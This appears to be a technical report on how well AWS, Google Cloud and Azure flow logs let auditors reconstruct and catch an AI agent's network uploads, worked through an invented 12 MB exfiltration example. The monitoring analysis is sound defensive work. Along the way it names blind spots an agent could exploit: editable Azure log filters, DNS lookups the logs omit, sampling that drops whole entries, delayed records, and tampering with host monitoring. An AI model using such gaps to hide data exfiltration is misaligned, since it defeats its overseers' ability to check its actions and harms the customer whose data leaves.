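The median rate is the least certain because two accuracies in its column imply different rates. Allowing for rounding, the 93 at 10,000 packets implies a rate between 7 and 9 percent, but the 97 in the row below implies only 3 to 6 percent. The other three columns each fit a single rate in every row. Perhaps someone rounded 97.8 down to 97 instead of up to 98. If the 97 is right and the 93 is wrong, the upload's error on a median host is about 9 to 12 percent.

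On the busiest hosts, each sampled packet represents about 760 packets, or more than 1 MB of the file, so sampling one more or one fewer packet changes the estimate by that much.

Suppose the agent's log shows a 12 MB upload and the flow record shows 16 MB. On a median host, chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so the auditor should look for 4 MB missing from the agent's log. On a host at the 99th percentile, the same gap is within the normal error.

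The auditor doesn't know which kind of host it was. No field gives the primary rate, so nobody can work out a record's error from that record alone. The auditor may be able to estimate the rate roughly from the smallest packet counts recorded for the same machine at around the same time. If Google Cloud scales up as in its example, a flow with a single sampled packet gets a packet count of one divided by the effective rate. If none of the counts is below 750, the host was probably very busy.

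The table makes an auditor's position look slightly better than it is, for two reasons. First, it uses each host's average rate, and the rate may have been lower during the 40 seconds that matter. Second, it ranks hosts, not traffic. Busy hosts carry more packets, so more than half of all packets probably pass through hosts that are worse than the median.

The percentage error shrinks quickly when an auditor adds records together. A hundred uploads like this one total 850,000 packets, and the error in that count is less than 1 percent on a median host and about 6 percent at the 99.9th percentile. Google Cloud suggests that about 100,000 packets are enough for spotting broad trends. An agent would reach that number by sending roughly 140 MB in full-sized packets. Google Cloud flow logs therefore measure how much an agent sent in a day much more accurately than the size of one file.

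### When the byte count is worse than the packet count

The table applies to bytes only if packets are of similar size. The upload's outgoing packets are, because nearly all of them are full, so their byte count is about as good as their packet count. (The paper requires the CV to be small compared with 1/c. Its own formula is more forgiving, and the difference is minor whenever CV is well below 1. A CV of 0.5 raises the error by only 12 percent of its value.)

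Suppose that 4 of the server's 4,250 replies carry 1,000 bytes of payload each and the rest are empty, which makes CV² + 1 about 1,060. On the median host, Google Cloud would sample around 340 of the replies, which gives an error of 11 percent in the packet count and about 350 percent in the byte count.

There is a 72 percent chance that the sample misses all four packets with content, in which case `bytes_sent` is zero. If the sample includes one of them, the record shows about 12,500 bytes, three times the true figure. So a `bytes_sent` of zero for the replies is poor evidence that a server sent nothing back. An agent could have received a short instruction or a password in those four packets.

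### Secondary sampling drops whole entries

When the secondary sampling rate is below 100 percent, Google Cloud recommends multiplying the packet count in the log by that rate before looking up its accuracy in the table. For example, a log with 200,000 packets at a 50 percent rate is as accurate as one with 100,000 packets at 100 percent. By that rule, halving the secondary rate would raise the upload's error on a median host only from 8 to 11 percent.

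That seems much too low for a single connection. Google Cloud says secondary sampling removes log entries, each of which can cover thousands of packets. The adjustment would be right if sampling removed packets one at a time. With a one-minute interval, the outgoing half of the upload is one entry. At 50 percent, Google Cloud either discards the entry or keeps it and doubles the count, so the log shows either nothing or about 24 MB.

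With the default five-second interval, the upload spans about eight entries of 1.5 MB each. If Google Cloud decides separately whether to keep each entry, the total is near 12 MB only when it keeps exactly four, which happens 27 percent of the time. The total falls between 6 and 18 MB in 93 percent of cases. If Google Cloud instead keeps or discards all of a connection's entries together, the total is again either zero or 24 MB.

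Over thousands of entries of similar size, these errors mostly cancel out, and the paper's rule becomes reasonable. Anyone who wants to check an agent's individual actions should set the secondary rate to 100 percent. Older configurations are especially worth checking, since a subnet set up through the Compute Engine API may still be losing half its entries.

### Blocked traffic can look like sent traffic

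Google Cloud samples outgoing packets before it applies firewall rules and incoming packets afterwards. The ordinary records therefore never include incoming packets that a rule blocks. They may include blocked outgoing packets, which count towards `packets_sent` and `bytes_sent` as though they had left.

A blocked TCP upload usually won't be mistaken for a successful one, because TCP normally sends no content until the other side has answered. The record would contain a few packets and zero bytes. UDP doesn't wait for an answer, so a program could send 12 MB to a forbidden address and the record might show 12 million bytes sent, although none got out. AWS would mark the same traffic REJECT, but an ordinary Google Cloud record has no field that shows whether traffic was blocked.

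For TCP, Google Cloud measures `rtt_msec` from when a machine sends data to when the acknowledgement arrives. A value such as 38 in the upload's record therefore means that the other side received at least some of the data.

Since 27 August 2026, Google Cloud has also written separate records for dropped traffic. If a firewall rule blocked the 12 MB sent over UDP, the log should now contain a pair of records like this (again with made-up values, and ignoring sampling error):

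| Field | Ordinary record | Drop record |
|---|---|---|
| `reporter` | SRC | SRC |
| `bytes_sent` | 12,000,000 | - |
| `disposition` | - | DROPPED |
| `drop_reason` | - | FIREWALL_DENY |
| `bytes_dropped` | - | 12,000,000 |
| `throughput_inclusion` | - | INCLUDED |

`disposition` is always DROPPED in a drop record and absent from every other kind, so it has no value equivalent to AWS's ACCEPT. `throughput_inclusion` shows whether the same reporter's `bytes_sent` includes the dropped bytes. If the value is INCLUDED, subtracting them gives the bytes that got through. If it is EXCLUDED, `bytes_sent` already leaves them out and needs no subtraction. Given where the sampling happens, outgoing packets that a firewall rule blocked should be INCLUDED, as in the table.

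The ordinary record still exists, so a query written before August 2026 that sums `bytes_sent` will keep counting blocked traffic as sent unless someone rewrites it to account for the drop records.

If the agent's machine sends data to another machine in the VPC and the receiver's firewall rules block it, the agent's machine still reports an ordinary record. Only the receiver's drop record shows that the data never arrived, and that record exists only if logging is on for the receiver's subnet. There is no such record for an outside server.

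The `drop_reason` field shows why traffic was dropped, which helps distinguish a forbidden attempt from an accident. FIREWALL_DENY means that a rule blocked the traffic, NO_MATCHING_ROUTE means that the network had no path to the destination, and QUEUE_OVERFLOW means that the host's software couldn't keep up. SPOOFED_SOURCE means that the machine sent packets from an address that its network interface doesn't have. This is relevant to anyone watching an agent because it can be caused by a program trying to disguise where its traffic comes from, though misconfigured software can also cause it.

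For blocked attempts before August 2026, the best source is Google Cloud's firewall log, which records the decisions of each firewall rule for which the customer has turned on logging. In one of Google Cloud's examples, a machine at 10.10.0.99 tries to reach port 80 on a machine at 10.20.0.99, and a rule on the sender's side blocks the attempt. The firewall log has an entry for that rule, with both addresses and the port. It has no entry for the receiver's rule, which would have allowed the traffic, because the attempt never reached that rule.

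## What does an Azure flow record contain?

Azure would record the 12 MB upload in two lines, one for the start of the connection and one for its end. The second line includes totals for both directions. Both lines sit inside nested JSON, a common text format for structured data. The record below is an invented example and omits four fields that hold identifiers and fixed values.

```
{
  "time": "2026-12-01T12:04:20Z",
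  "flowLogVersion": 4,
  "macAddress": "0022AA33BB44",
  "targetResourceID": "/subscriptions/.../virtualNetworks/agent-vnet",
  "flowRecords": { "flows": [ {
    "aclID": "00aa00aa-bb11-cc22-dd33-44ee44ee44ee",
    "flowGroups": [ {
      "rule": "DefaultRule_AllowInternetOutBound",
      "flowTuples": [
        "1796126590093,10.0.1.5,203.0.113.5,49312,443,6,O,B,NX,0,0,0,0",
        "1796126630021,10.0.1.5,203.0.113.5,49312,443,6,O,E,NX,8500,12500000,4250,230000"
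      ]
    } ]
  } ] }
}
```

The outermost level of the record describes the flow log and gives the hardware address (`macAddress`) of the network interface where Azure captured the traffic. The next level gives the ID (`aclID`) of the access control list, the set of firewall rules that evaluated the traffic. Within that level, `rule` names the rule that allowed or denied the traffic. The innermost level is a list of flow tuples, each a string of thirteen comma-separated values.

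The table explains the second tuple, using Microsoft's definitions.

| Position | Field | Value here | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time stamp | 1796126630021 | Milliseconds since the start of 1970 |
| 2 | Source IP | 10.0.1.5 | The agent's machine |
| 3 | Destination IP | 203.0.113.5 | The outside server |
| 4 | Source port | 49312 | A temporary port |
| 5 | Destination port | 443 | The usual port for encrypted web traffic |
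| 6 | Protocol | 6 | TCP |
| 7 | Flow direction | O | Outbound (I is inbound) |
| 8 | Flow state | E | The flow ended |
| 9 | Flow encryption | NX | Azure's own network encryption did not apply |
| 10 | Packets sent | 8500 | From source to destination since the last update |
| 11 | Bytes sent | 12500000 | The same, in bytes |
| 12 | Packets received | 4250 | From destination to source since the last update |
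| 13 | Bytes received | 230000 | The same, in bytes |

Azure's byte counts include packet headers, as AWS's do, so the upload comes to 12.5 million bytes. Microsoft says the logs record all IP flows and doesn't mention sampling, so the counts should be exact.

The record does not name the virtual machine, so an auditor has to identify it from its MAC address or private IP address. This is easy while the machine exists and harder after someone has deleted it.

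Azure records traffic at the network interface of each supported machine or service (HarshaCS, 2024, *Network traffic observability with virtual network flow logs*). If the agent sent its file to another machine in the same logged network, both interfaces should record the transfer, one as outbound (O) and the other as inbound (I), so a query should count only one of the two records.

### The name of the rule

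Azure's format has a field for the firewall rule that let a packet through, which AWS's lacks. The rule can come from a network security group, which covers a subnet or a network interface, or from Azure Virtual Network Manager, which administrators use to apply rules to many virtual networks at once. In a demonstration by HarshaCS, a Virtual Network Manager rule named "nossh" blocks SSH to every machine in a virtual network, and the rule's name appears in the logged data.

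The rule in the constructed record, `DefaultRule_AllowInternetOutBound`, comes from Microsoft's sample log. As its name suggests, it lets machines reach the internet by default. An upload logged under this rule went through because no stricter rule blocked it, and nobody had to approve the destination.

Customers can use rule names to sort an agent's traffic in advance. If an administrator writes a rule called `allow-model-api` for the addresses of the model company's API, the agent's routine calls appear under that name, and the default rule's group contains only traffic to other destinations. This won't separate two agents that use the same API, but it can shorten the list of connections that need an explanation.

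### Flow states and incremental counts

The eighth value gives the state of the flow:

| State | Meaning | Counts |
|---|---|---|
| B | The flow began | None, shown as zeros or blanks |
| C | The flow is continuing; Azure reports every five minutes | Traffic since the previous tuple |
| E | The flow ended | Traffic since the previous tuple |
| D | Azure denied the flow | Zeros in Microsoft's sample |

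The upload lasts only 40 seconds, so it has no C tuple, and the E tuple contains the whole total. For longer connections the auditor has to add the tuples up. Microsoft gives the example of an outside computer at 203.0.113.105 that connects to port 23 on a machine at 10.0.0.5:

| State | Packets sent | Bytes sent | Packets received | Bytes received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | | | | |
| C | 1,021 | 588,096 | 8,005 | 4,610,880 |
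| E | 52 | 29,952 | 47 | 27,072 |
| Sum | 1,073 | 618,048 | 8,052 | 4,637,952 |

The connection carried 1,073 + 8,052 = 9,125 packets and 618,048 + 4,637,952 = 5,256,000 bytes. Anyone who read the E tuple as the final total would count 99 packets, about 1 percent of the real number.

Incremental counts also mean that a later tuple can't make up for a lost one. If the C tuple in this example were lost, 99 percent of the traffic would go uncounted, and the counts in the E tuple would look like those of a small, complete connection. With running totals, the last tuple would still show the correct total.

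(The figures are evidently invented, since each pair of counts works out at exactly 576 bytes per packet. All three tuples also have the same time stamp, and it is in seconds, whereas the sample log uses milliseconds. A script that reads these logs should probably accept both.)

The words "sent" and "received" are also easy to misread, because they describe traffic from the source's point of view. In this example the source is the outside computer, so the 4.6 million bytes it "received" are bytes that the customer's machine sent. To measure what an agent's machine sent, a query has to add the bytes sent in its outbound flows to the bytes received in its inbound flows. A query that adds up only "bytes sent" would miss a file that someone fetched from the machine, and would instead count whatever they uploaded to it.

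Because one tuple covers both directions, its source seems to show which side opened the connection. In every allowed flow in Microsoft's sample log, the source has a high, temporary port and the destination has port 443, which is consistent with this reading. Microsoft's definitions don't state it, so the ports are worth checking in each case. If the inference is right, Azure's default records show who opened a connection, while AWS records need the optional `tcp-flags` field to show this.

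For blocked traffic, an Azure D (denied) tuple shows the attempt and the address but apparently not how much data the program tried to send, which most AWS REJECT records and Google Cloud's drop records do show. All nine denied flows in the sample log have zeros in their four counts.

### A log that leaves some tuples out

Customers can tell Azure to keep only some states. Microsoft's *Flow Logs*, the reference for the API that creates these logs, describes an optional setting called `recordTypes`, and its sample request sets it to "B,E". That value saves storage and loses nothing from the record of a 40-second upload, but it drops the C tuples. In the port 23 example, this loses the counts for 9,026 of the 9,125 packets, assuming Azure still calculates the E tuple in the usual way. It also drops every D tuple, which removes the evidence that an agent tried to reach somewhere forbidden.

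A separate filter selects traffic by address, port, protocol, direction or encryption status. Each field accepts both "equals" and "does not equal", according to Microsoft's guide for Azure's Chinese regions, *筛选虚拟网络流日志(预览版)* ("Filter virtual network flow logs (preview)"). The filter `dstip!=203.0.113.5` should therefore record everything except connections to that server. The guide also shows how to change the filter on an existing log without recreating it. On AWS, a customer who wants a different format has to create a new flow log, which leaves a more obvious trace.

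An auditor needs the log's settings, and ideally the history of changes to them, before drawing conclusions from the records. An agent with permission to edit the filter could hide traffic to one destination while the log kept recording other traffic as normal.

### What NX means

The upload's tuple has the code NX, for "unencrypted", even though the connection is encrypted. The encryption codes refer to virtual network encryption, an Azure feature that protects traffic between virtual machines by sending it through an encrypted tunnel. According to Microsoft, the feature covers only traffic between private addresses, so a connection to an internet server gets NX whether or not the programs at each end encrypt it.

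Those programs usually have their own encryption, TLS, which protects web addresses beginning with https. None of Azure's codes indicates whether TLS was used, so NX on port 443 doesn't mean that anyone could have read the content. According to Microsoft, for example, virtual network encryption doesn't cover traffic between machines in its Kubernetes service and a control system outside the virtual network, but that traffic always uses TLS.

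| Code | What happened |
|---|---|
| `X` | Azure encrypted the connection |
| `NX` | The feature was off, or the other end doesn't have it |
| `NX_HW_NOT_SUPPORTED` | The physical host can't encrypt |
| `NX_SW_NOT_READY` | The host's software wasn't ready, and Azure dropped the packet |
| `NX_NOT_SUPPORTED` | The host couldn't set up an encrypted session, and Azure dropped the packet |
| `NX_NOT_ACCEPTED` | Both ends required encryption, it failed, and Azure dropped the packet |
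| `NX_LOCAL_DST` | Both machines were on the same host, where Azure doesn't encrypt |
| `NX_FALLBACK` | Encryption failed, and Azure let the traffic through without it |

The three codes that mean Azure dropped a packet are the useful ones for an auditor, because they help show whether data arrived. When encryption settings cause a denial, `aclID` and `rule` both contain "unspecified".

### The processed table is not the log

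Azure also sells traffic analytics, which processes the raw records into a searchable table. The table adds the names of virtual machines and subnets, which the raw records lack. According to Microsoft, the service also combines all flows that have the same source address, destination address, destination port, rule, direction and protocol within a processing interval, which is an hour by default. It ignores the source port, which distinguishes connections that otherwise match on these fields.

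If the agent uploaded a hundred files to the same server in an hour, the raw log would have at least two tuples for each upload, but the table could have one row with a count of a hundred flows. The size of a 12 MB upload would be included only in the hour's total. The row also references the stored file, which keeps the separate tuples.

According to Microsoft, the `SrcIp` and `DestIp` columns are blank for traffic to or from public addresses. Other columns hold those addresses, along with their packet and byte counts. *Azure VNet Flow Logs with Terraform* (Baig, 2025) offers a sample query to list the addresses that a given machine has communicated with, but the query keeps only rows where `DestIp` isn't blank. If the column behaves as Microsoft describes, the results would leave out every outside server.

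### Archives in the older format

Azure customers used network security group flow logs before virtual network flow logs became generally available in April 2024. According to Microsoft's *Flow logging for network security groups*, customers have been unable to create new network security group flow logs since 30 June 2025, and Microsoft will retire the feature on 30 September 2027. *Network Security and Management* (Helm, 2026) still listed that retirement date in August 2026. Microsoft will delete the remaining log configurations, but records already in storage will stay for as long as the customer's retention settings allow. An investigation into an agent's actions in 2025 may well depend on those records.

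The old format has two versions. A version 1 tuple has eight values and no counts. A version 2 tuple has thirteen values, the same number as today's, but three positions have different contents:

| Format | Position 6 | Position 8 | Position 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, version 2 | T (TCP) or U (UDP) | A (allowed) or D (denied) | B, C or E |
| Current | Protocol number, such as 6 for TCP | B, C, E or D | Encryption code |

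A script that finds allowed traffic by searching for A in position 8 works on the old files but finds nothing in the new ones. It may not report an error, because the new records have the expected number of values and D still means denied.

The older logs also lack packet and byte counts for some flows. Azure's platform didn't track inbound connections allowed by a customer's own TCP rules, and Microsoft says the logs have no counts for those flows. If an administrator had written a rule to allow SSH and someone used it to copy a file from the agent's machine, the archive could show the connection but not whether it carried 12 MB or a few keystrokes. Customers could avoid this problem by setting a flow timeout of 4 to 30 minutes on the virtual network, so an auditor should check whether that setting was on at the time. The definitions of the old counts also mention only TCP, which suggests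 that the logs never included counts for UDP traffic.

The older logging could fail on machines with heavy traffic. Microsoft advises moving such machines to the new logs, without saying how often failures happened or what they looked like in the file.

It can also be hard to find the right file. Each of the older logs belongs to one security group, and a machine may have one group on its subnet and another on its network interface. Azure records allowed traffic only in the log of the group it processed last, and the order can change, so an auditor has to check both logs. Some entries describe traffic that never reached the machine. If a machine had no public address and used one that Azure had assigned for outgoing connections, its log could include attempts from the internet to reach that address, even though Azure had blocked them.

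The changeover can also leave the same connection recorded in both formats. Baig advises customers to run both kinds of log side by side for a while to check the new one. Microsoft recommends turning the old one off first, because running both on the same machines can produce duplicates. For archives from the migration period, an auditor should count only one format.

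## How precisely does a record date an event, and how soon can it be read?

The example records for the 12 MB upload all give 12:03:10 and 12:03:50 as its start and end. On AWS, the times in a real record could be off by up to a minute. On all three clouds, the upload would probably finish before anyone could read its record.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation interval | Up to 10 minutes by default, up to 1 minute by choice; always 1 minute or less on Nitro machines | 5 seconds by default; 30 seconds or 1, 5, 10 or 15 minutes by choice | Collection every minute; counts for open connections every 5 minutes |
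| What the times mark | First and last packet in the interval | First and last sampled packet in the interval | When the flow began, continued, ended or met a denial |
| Format | Whole seconds | Date and time, with room for fractions of a second | Milliseconds |
| Stated error | Up to 60 seconds | None stated | None stated |
| Usual delivery | About 5 minutes to CloudWatch, AWS's log service, or 10 to S3, on a "best effort" basis | No stated time; some log entries arrive minutes late | No stated time for files; traffic analytics can take an hour or more |

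The timestamps mostly help to date the start and end of a connection. The precision for anything in between depends more on the aggregation interval. Suppose an agent keeps one connection open for an hour and sends 12 MB through it at some point. The logs would place that transfer within about five seconds on Google Cloud's default setting, about a minute on an AWS Nitro machine, five minutes on Azure, and ten minutes on an older AWS machine with the default setting.

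*Amazon VPC Flow Logs Now Support 1-minute Aggregation Intervals* (2020) announced the one-minute setting at no charge beyond the usual log delivery rates. The setting produces more records, so the bill can still rise. It may matter even for customers whose machines all run on Nitro, because AWS's guarantee covers only interfaces attached to those machines, and a log on a NAT gateway could still have ten-minute intervals.

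### How far out the times can be

Under AWS's current definitions, the `start` time may be up to 60 seconds before a packet arrived or up to 60 seconds after one left, and the `end` time may be up to 60 seconds late. Under an earlier version, both times could be late but not early.

AWS's ping example fits the newer wording better. The record of the four pings starts at 1432917027, and the record of the four replies starts 67 seconds later, although a machine normally answers a ping within milliseconds. Two start times that could only be late, each by up to 60 seconds, couldn't be that far apart, but if one can be early and the other late, the gap can reach two minutes.

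If an AWS record runs from 12:03:10 to 12:03:50, the first packet could have passed as early as 12:02:10, and the last passed between 12:02:50 and 12:03:50. The investigator has a 100-second window for an event recorded as lasting 40 seconds. The actual duration is uncertain too, so dividing the bytes by the recorded duration gives only a rough speed.

Some start and end times in AWS's published examples look more like the limits of an interval than the times of particular packets. In the port 5001 example, the client opens two connections, and all four records for the first interval have the same start and end times, although one connection sent 8 packets and the other 70. The next two records start in the same second that those four end, and last 180 seconds. One of them covers 23 million bytes, which could have passed at any point in those three minutes.

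The upload would also often be split between records. If one-minute intervals begin at random moments, a 40-second connection has a two-in-three chance of spanning two of them. AWS told a customer that one exchange might appear as two, three or four records, depending on where the intervals fall.

Google Cloud takes a record's times from the packets it samples, so their accuracy depends on the sampling. A median host would sample a packet from the upload about every 0.06 seconds, which would barely affect the times. One of the busiest hosts might sample only 11 packets in all. With a one-minute interval, the record would then make the upload look about 33 seconds long on average, because the first sampled packet comes a little after the upload starts and the last a little before it ends.

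Azure's times have three decimal places, but they probably aren't accurate to the millisecond. In Microsoft's sample log, one connection from port 22732 begins and ends in the same millisecond, even though it carried seven packets and more than 5,000 bytes across both directions. A TCP connection needs at least one round trip to open and another to fetch anything, which is hard to complete in a millisecond. Errors this small hardly matter for finding out what an agent did at 12:03, though they could matter for ordering two nearly simultaneous connections.

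### When the upload becomes readable

The next table shows the upload in each cloud. The example uses a Nitro machine on AWS and default settings elsewhere. A record is "readable" when an investigator can find it with a search or open the file that contains it.

| Where the investigator looks | What appears | Times on the records | Readable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, CloudWatch | One or two records in each direction | 12:03:10 to 12:03:50, up to a minute out | About 12:09 or 12:10 |
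| AWS, S3 | The same records, in a file | The same | About 12:14 or 12:15 |
| Google Cloud, Cloud Logging | Up to nine entries in each direction | Within five-second intervals from 12:03:10 to 12:03:50 | No stated time; the last interval closes by 12:03:55 |
| Azure, stored files | A B tuple and an E tuple | 12:03:10.093 and 12:03:50.021 | No stated time; after 12:04:20 in the example |
| Azure, traffic analytics | One row, possibly combined with other connections | First and last occurrence within the hour | As late as about 14:04 |

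AWS counts delivery time from the close of the interval, which on a Nitro machine comes at most a minute after the upload ends. On an older machine, a ten-minute interval might not close until nearly 12:14. The record would then reach CloudWatch at about 12:19 and S3 at about 12:24.

According to AWS's *Flow log files*, AWS publishes files to S3 every five minutes, and a file with 16:20 in its name contains records with end times from 16:20:00 to 16:24:59. The upload's record would therefore be in a file labelled 12:00, a time before the upload began. S3's "Last modified" field shows when the file arrived.

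Google Cloud's *Access flow logs* explains where to find entries but doesn't give a delivery time. eWeek's *Google Introduces Network Logging, Monitoring Tool for Cloud Customers* (2018) described the feature as "near real-time" when it launched. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot log-based metrics*, which covers Cloud Logging in general, warns that an entry's timestamp and its arrival time can differ by minutes in some cases.

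Customers can measure the delay by subtracting a record's `end_time`, the time of the last sampled packet, from the `receiveTimestamp` of its Cloud Logging entry. pub.dev's *receiveTimestamp property* defines this field as the time when Logging received the entry.

An entry may not be searchable as soon as it arrives. At 10:23 Pacific time on 19 April 2019, Google Cloud (2019) reported that customers couldn't search any logs received since 09:27. Exported copies didn't have the same delay, so a customer who sent logs to a second system could have kept searching them there. This was a single incident more than seven years ago, but it shows that an entry can become searchable later than its `receiveTimestamp` suggests.

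Azure's raw logs probably become available fairly quickly. In Microsoft's sample log, the tuples are 30 to 63 seconds older than the time stamp on their batch. A Microsoft sample in the older format has batches stamped one minute apart. The older logs go into one file per hour for each network interface, but new data probably arrives more often than that, because traffic analytics can collect it from storage every ten minutes.

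The two tuples for the upload may arrive in different batches. A query that covers only the batch with the B tuple would show a connection with zero bytes, and the real total would arrive a minute later.

Traffic analytics adds much more delay. By default it collects the files every hour, and Microsoft says that adding the extra details and loading the results can take up to another hour. If the upload just misses one collection, the results may not be ready until about 14:04. Collecting every ten minutes could bring that forward to about 13:14. Baig gives prices of $3.50 per gigabyte for ten-minute collection and $2.30 for hourly collection.

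The processed table also loses timing detail because it combines similar connections. If the agent uploads files to the same server at 12:03, 12:20 and 12:55, the combined row may start at 12:03 and end at 12:55, just as it would for a single 52-minute connection.

### What adding up removes

Programs often reuse a connection for many requests, because opening a new one takes time. All the requests have the same five-tuple, so the provider adds them together. The table compares three ways an agent could send 12 MB over one connection, ignoring sampling error and assuming the intervals line up with the upload.

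| What the agent sent from 12:03:10 to 12:03:50 | AWS, one interval | Google Cloud, five-second intervals | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 12 MB file at a steady speed | 12.5 MB | Eight entries of about 1.5 MB | 12.5 MB |
| Forty requests of 300 KB, one each second | 12.5 MB | Eight entries of about 1.5 MB | 12.5 MB |
| A greeting, a pause, then a 12 MB file in the last five seconds | 12.5 MB | Nearly everything in the last entry | 12.5 MB |

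Google Cloud's shorter intervals show the pause, but they don't distinguish one large file from forty small requests. The forty requests would bring forty responses instead of one, which might add a few dozen packets and several kilobytes to the return traffic. Ordinary variation in the number of acknowledgements could easily hide that difference.

The difference can matter to an auditor. Forty requests of 300 KB might be an agent sending screenshots to a model's API as part of its job, while a single 12 MB file might be a copy of a customer database. The auditor would need the agent's own log to tell which it was.

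Flow logs can also fail to show the order of events. Suppose an agent read a web page and uploaded a file within the same minute. An instruction on the page could have caused the upload only if the agent read the page first. On AWS, an investigator can be sure of the order from the start times alone only when they are more than two minutes apart, because one could be a minute early and the other a minute late.

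A customer who was writing rules to detect attacks ran into the same problem within one connection. The two records, one for each direction, had the same start and end times, and each showed 2 packets and 80 bytes. The customer asked AWS which side had sent first and whether a hidden offset could show it. AWS replied that no such field exists and software can't work out the order from the records. It suggested looking at the destination port or adding fields such as `tcp-flags`. These can show who opened the connection, but not the order of the messages that followed.

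Azure's logs are the most useful for dating an event because they give each connection its own start time in milliseconds. Azure groups the connection tuples by firewall rule, so an investigator has to sort them by time before reading them as a sequence. In Microsoft's sample log, for example, blocked attempts from 08:59:49 come after permitted connections from 09:00:03.

### Stopping an agent or reconstructing what it did

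A 40-second upload would finish before anyone could use these logs to stop it. A longer upload is more likely to be stopped partway, but a lot of data could leave first. An agent that kept uploading at the same 0.3 MB a second would send about 108 MB before the first record reached CloudWatch, about 200 MB before it reached S3, and more than 2 GB in the two hours that traffic analytics can take. Many cloud machines can upload far faster than this.

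Azure's raw log has an advantage for long transfers because the B tuple appears before the connection ends. That tuple has no byte count, but an alarm for connections to unapproved addresses doesn't need one.

An automated detector adds further delay. Google Cloud says its Event Threat Detection service analyses flow logs along with other logs. According to Google Cloud's *When to expect findings in Security Command Center*, a finding generally appears less than 15 minutes after the log entry is written. An alert about the upload could therefore appear at around 12:19, or later if the entry was slow to arrive.

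A search can miss a record that arrives late. In the customer's example, CloudWatch shows each record's `start` field as its time, so the upload's record would appear under 12:03:10 even if it arrived at 12:09. Suppose a monitoring script runs every five minutes and searches the previous five. At 12:05 the record hasn't arrived, and at 12:10 the script searches only from 12:05 onwards, so it never finds the upload. Each search should reach back well beyond the usual delay, and the script should skip records it has already processed.

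Flow logs can still help limit the damage. For example, someone who sees the first upload in the logs can shut down the machine before the agent sends a second file. Preventing the first upload requires a firewall rule that already blocks unapproved addresses.

The interval matters more than the delay for reconstructing events, because investigators can't split a ten-minute total afterwards. They also need to start before the records expire. Google Cloud keeps flow logs in Cloud Logging for 30 days by default, so someone who began investigating the 1 December upload on 5 January would be too late unless the customer had extended that period or exported the logs.

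## Which traffic is never recorded?

All three clouds log the kind of traffic in the 12 MB upload, which is an ordinary TCP connection through the machine's own interface. The agent's machine usually does a few other things first, though, and some of those leave no flow record. On AWS the full sequence might look like this, with invented times and host name:

| Time | What the machine does | Flow record |
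|---|---|---|
| 12:03:02 | Reads temporary credentials from the metadata service | None |
| 12:03:03 | Asks Amazon's DNS server for the address of S3 | None |
| 12:03:04 | Downloads the 12 MB file from S3 | Yes |
| 12:03:09 | Asks Amazon's DNS server for the address of `files.example.com` | None |
| 12:03:10 | Uploads the file to 203.0.113.5 | Yes |

AWS lists ten kinds of traffic that its flow logs omit. Most are routine network upkeep, but DNS lookups and metadata requests matter much more to an auditor, because a lookup can carry data out of the network and the metadata service provides credentials.

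### Name lookups

AWS flow logs omit the queries that machines send to the DNS resolver that comes with every VPC. A program needs a numerical address before it can connect to `files.example.com`, so it sends the name to the resolver, which replies with 203.0.113.5. AWS's resolver is called Route 53 Resolver or the Amazon DNS server. Engineers also call it the ".2 resolver", because its address is normally the first address of the VPC plus two, such as 10.0.0.2.

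A DNS lookup can carry data out of the network. If the resolver doesn't already know an address, it sends the query to the name server responsible for that domain. A program can put data in the name it looks up, and whoever runs that server can read it. The agent's machine contacts only Amazon's resolver, which sends the query on to the outside server, so the machine's flow log doesn't include the outside server's address.

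DNS lookups are a slow way to move a file because a name can have at most 253 characters. A 12 MB file would take more than 47,000 lookups, but a password fits in one. In March, the security company BeyondTrust (2026) disclosed that Amazon Bedrock AgentCore's hosted sandbox for agents' code allowed outbound lookups. AWS fixed this in April.

The resolver's query log fills this gap. AWS introduced it in August 2020, and customers have to turn it on. According to AWS's *Amazon Route 53 Resolver Now Supports VPC DNS Query Logging* (2020), it records the name queried, the response, and the source address and ID of the machine that sent the query. In the example, it would record that 10.0.1.5 queried `files.example.com` at 12:03:09 and received 203.0.113.5. An auditor could then attach a probable host name to the flow record that starts a second later.

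AWS's *Resolver query logging* explains that the query log also leaves out queries the resolver answers from its cache of recent answers. If another machine in the VPC looked up `files.example.com` a minute earlier, the agent's lookup might leave no entry. A missing entry is therefore weak evidence that the agent never looked up a name.

The cache is less of a problem for detecting data leaks. When the resolver answers from its cache, it doesn't forward the query, so the domain's owner learns nothing. A program that sends data in lookups therefore has to keep using new names, and those should appear in the log.

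### Lookups through other DNS servers

AWS makes one exception to the DNS exclusion. If a customer runs its own DNS server, flow logs record all traffic to that server. If a company's server is at 10.0.0.53, for example, each lookup from the agent's machine leaves a flow record with that address, port 53 and a byte count, but not the domain name being looked up. The auditor needs the DNS server's own log for that.

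Many such servers forward queries they can't answer to Amazon's resolver, and flow logs exclude that traffic too. The resolver's query log would record the forwarded queries, but presumably with the company's DNS server as the source instead of the agent's machine.

An agent's machine can also send DNS lookups to a public resolver. AWS's exclusion doesn't cover these lookups, so they should appear in the flow logs. They never reach Amazon's resolver, so its query log can't include them. An auditor who wants to account for all lookups therefore needs both logs.

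Encrypted DNS lookups are harder to spot because a program can send them over HTTPS to port 443, where they look like any other web traffic in a flow log. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, advises Google Cloud customers who want complete DNS logs to block outgoing traffic to UDP port 53 and TCP port 443. Blocking all of port 443 would also cut the agent off from its model's API. Restricting outgoing traffic to a list of permitted addresses would prevent most of the lookups that bypass DNS logs and let the agent keep working.

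### Credentials from the metadata service

The metadata service, at 169.254.169.254, gives a machine information about itself, such as its ID and network settings. If the customer has assigned the machine a role, the service also supplies temporary credentials for that role. AWS's command-line tools look for credentials there automatically, so an agent that runs a command to copy a file from S3 may trigger a request to the service without intending to.

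AWS's flow logs omit traffic to and from the instance metadata address, 169.254.169.254, so they can't show whether or how often a program on the machine read the credentials served there.

An audit log of calls to the cloud's own services fills part of the gap. On AWS this is CloudTrail, which records who made a call, when, and from which address. It shows what someone did with the credentials, though not which program read them. It can also cover a case that flow logs miss entirely. If the agent sends the credentials to an outsider, who uses them from a computer elsewhere, neither end of that traffic is in the customer's VPC. CloudTrail would still record the call and the outsider's address. (For reads of individual files in S3, the customer has to turn on an extra category of events in advance.)

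Host-level monitoring, which is security software on the machine, can record the request and the program that made it. An agent with administrator rights might be able to tamper with this monitoring, as it might with its own log. Sending each record to another system as it is created protects the records sent before any tampering.

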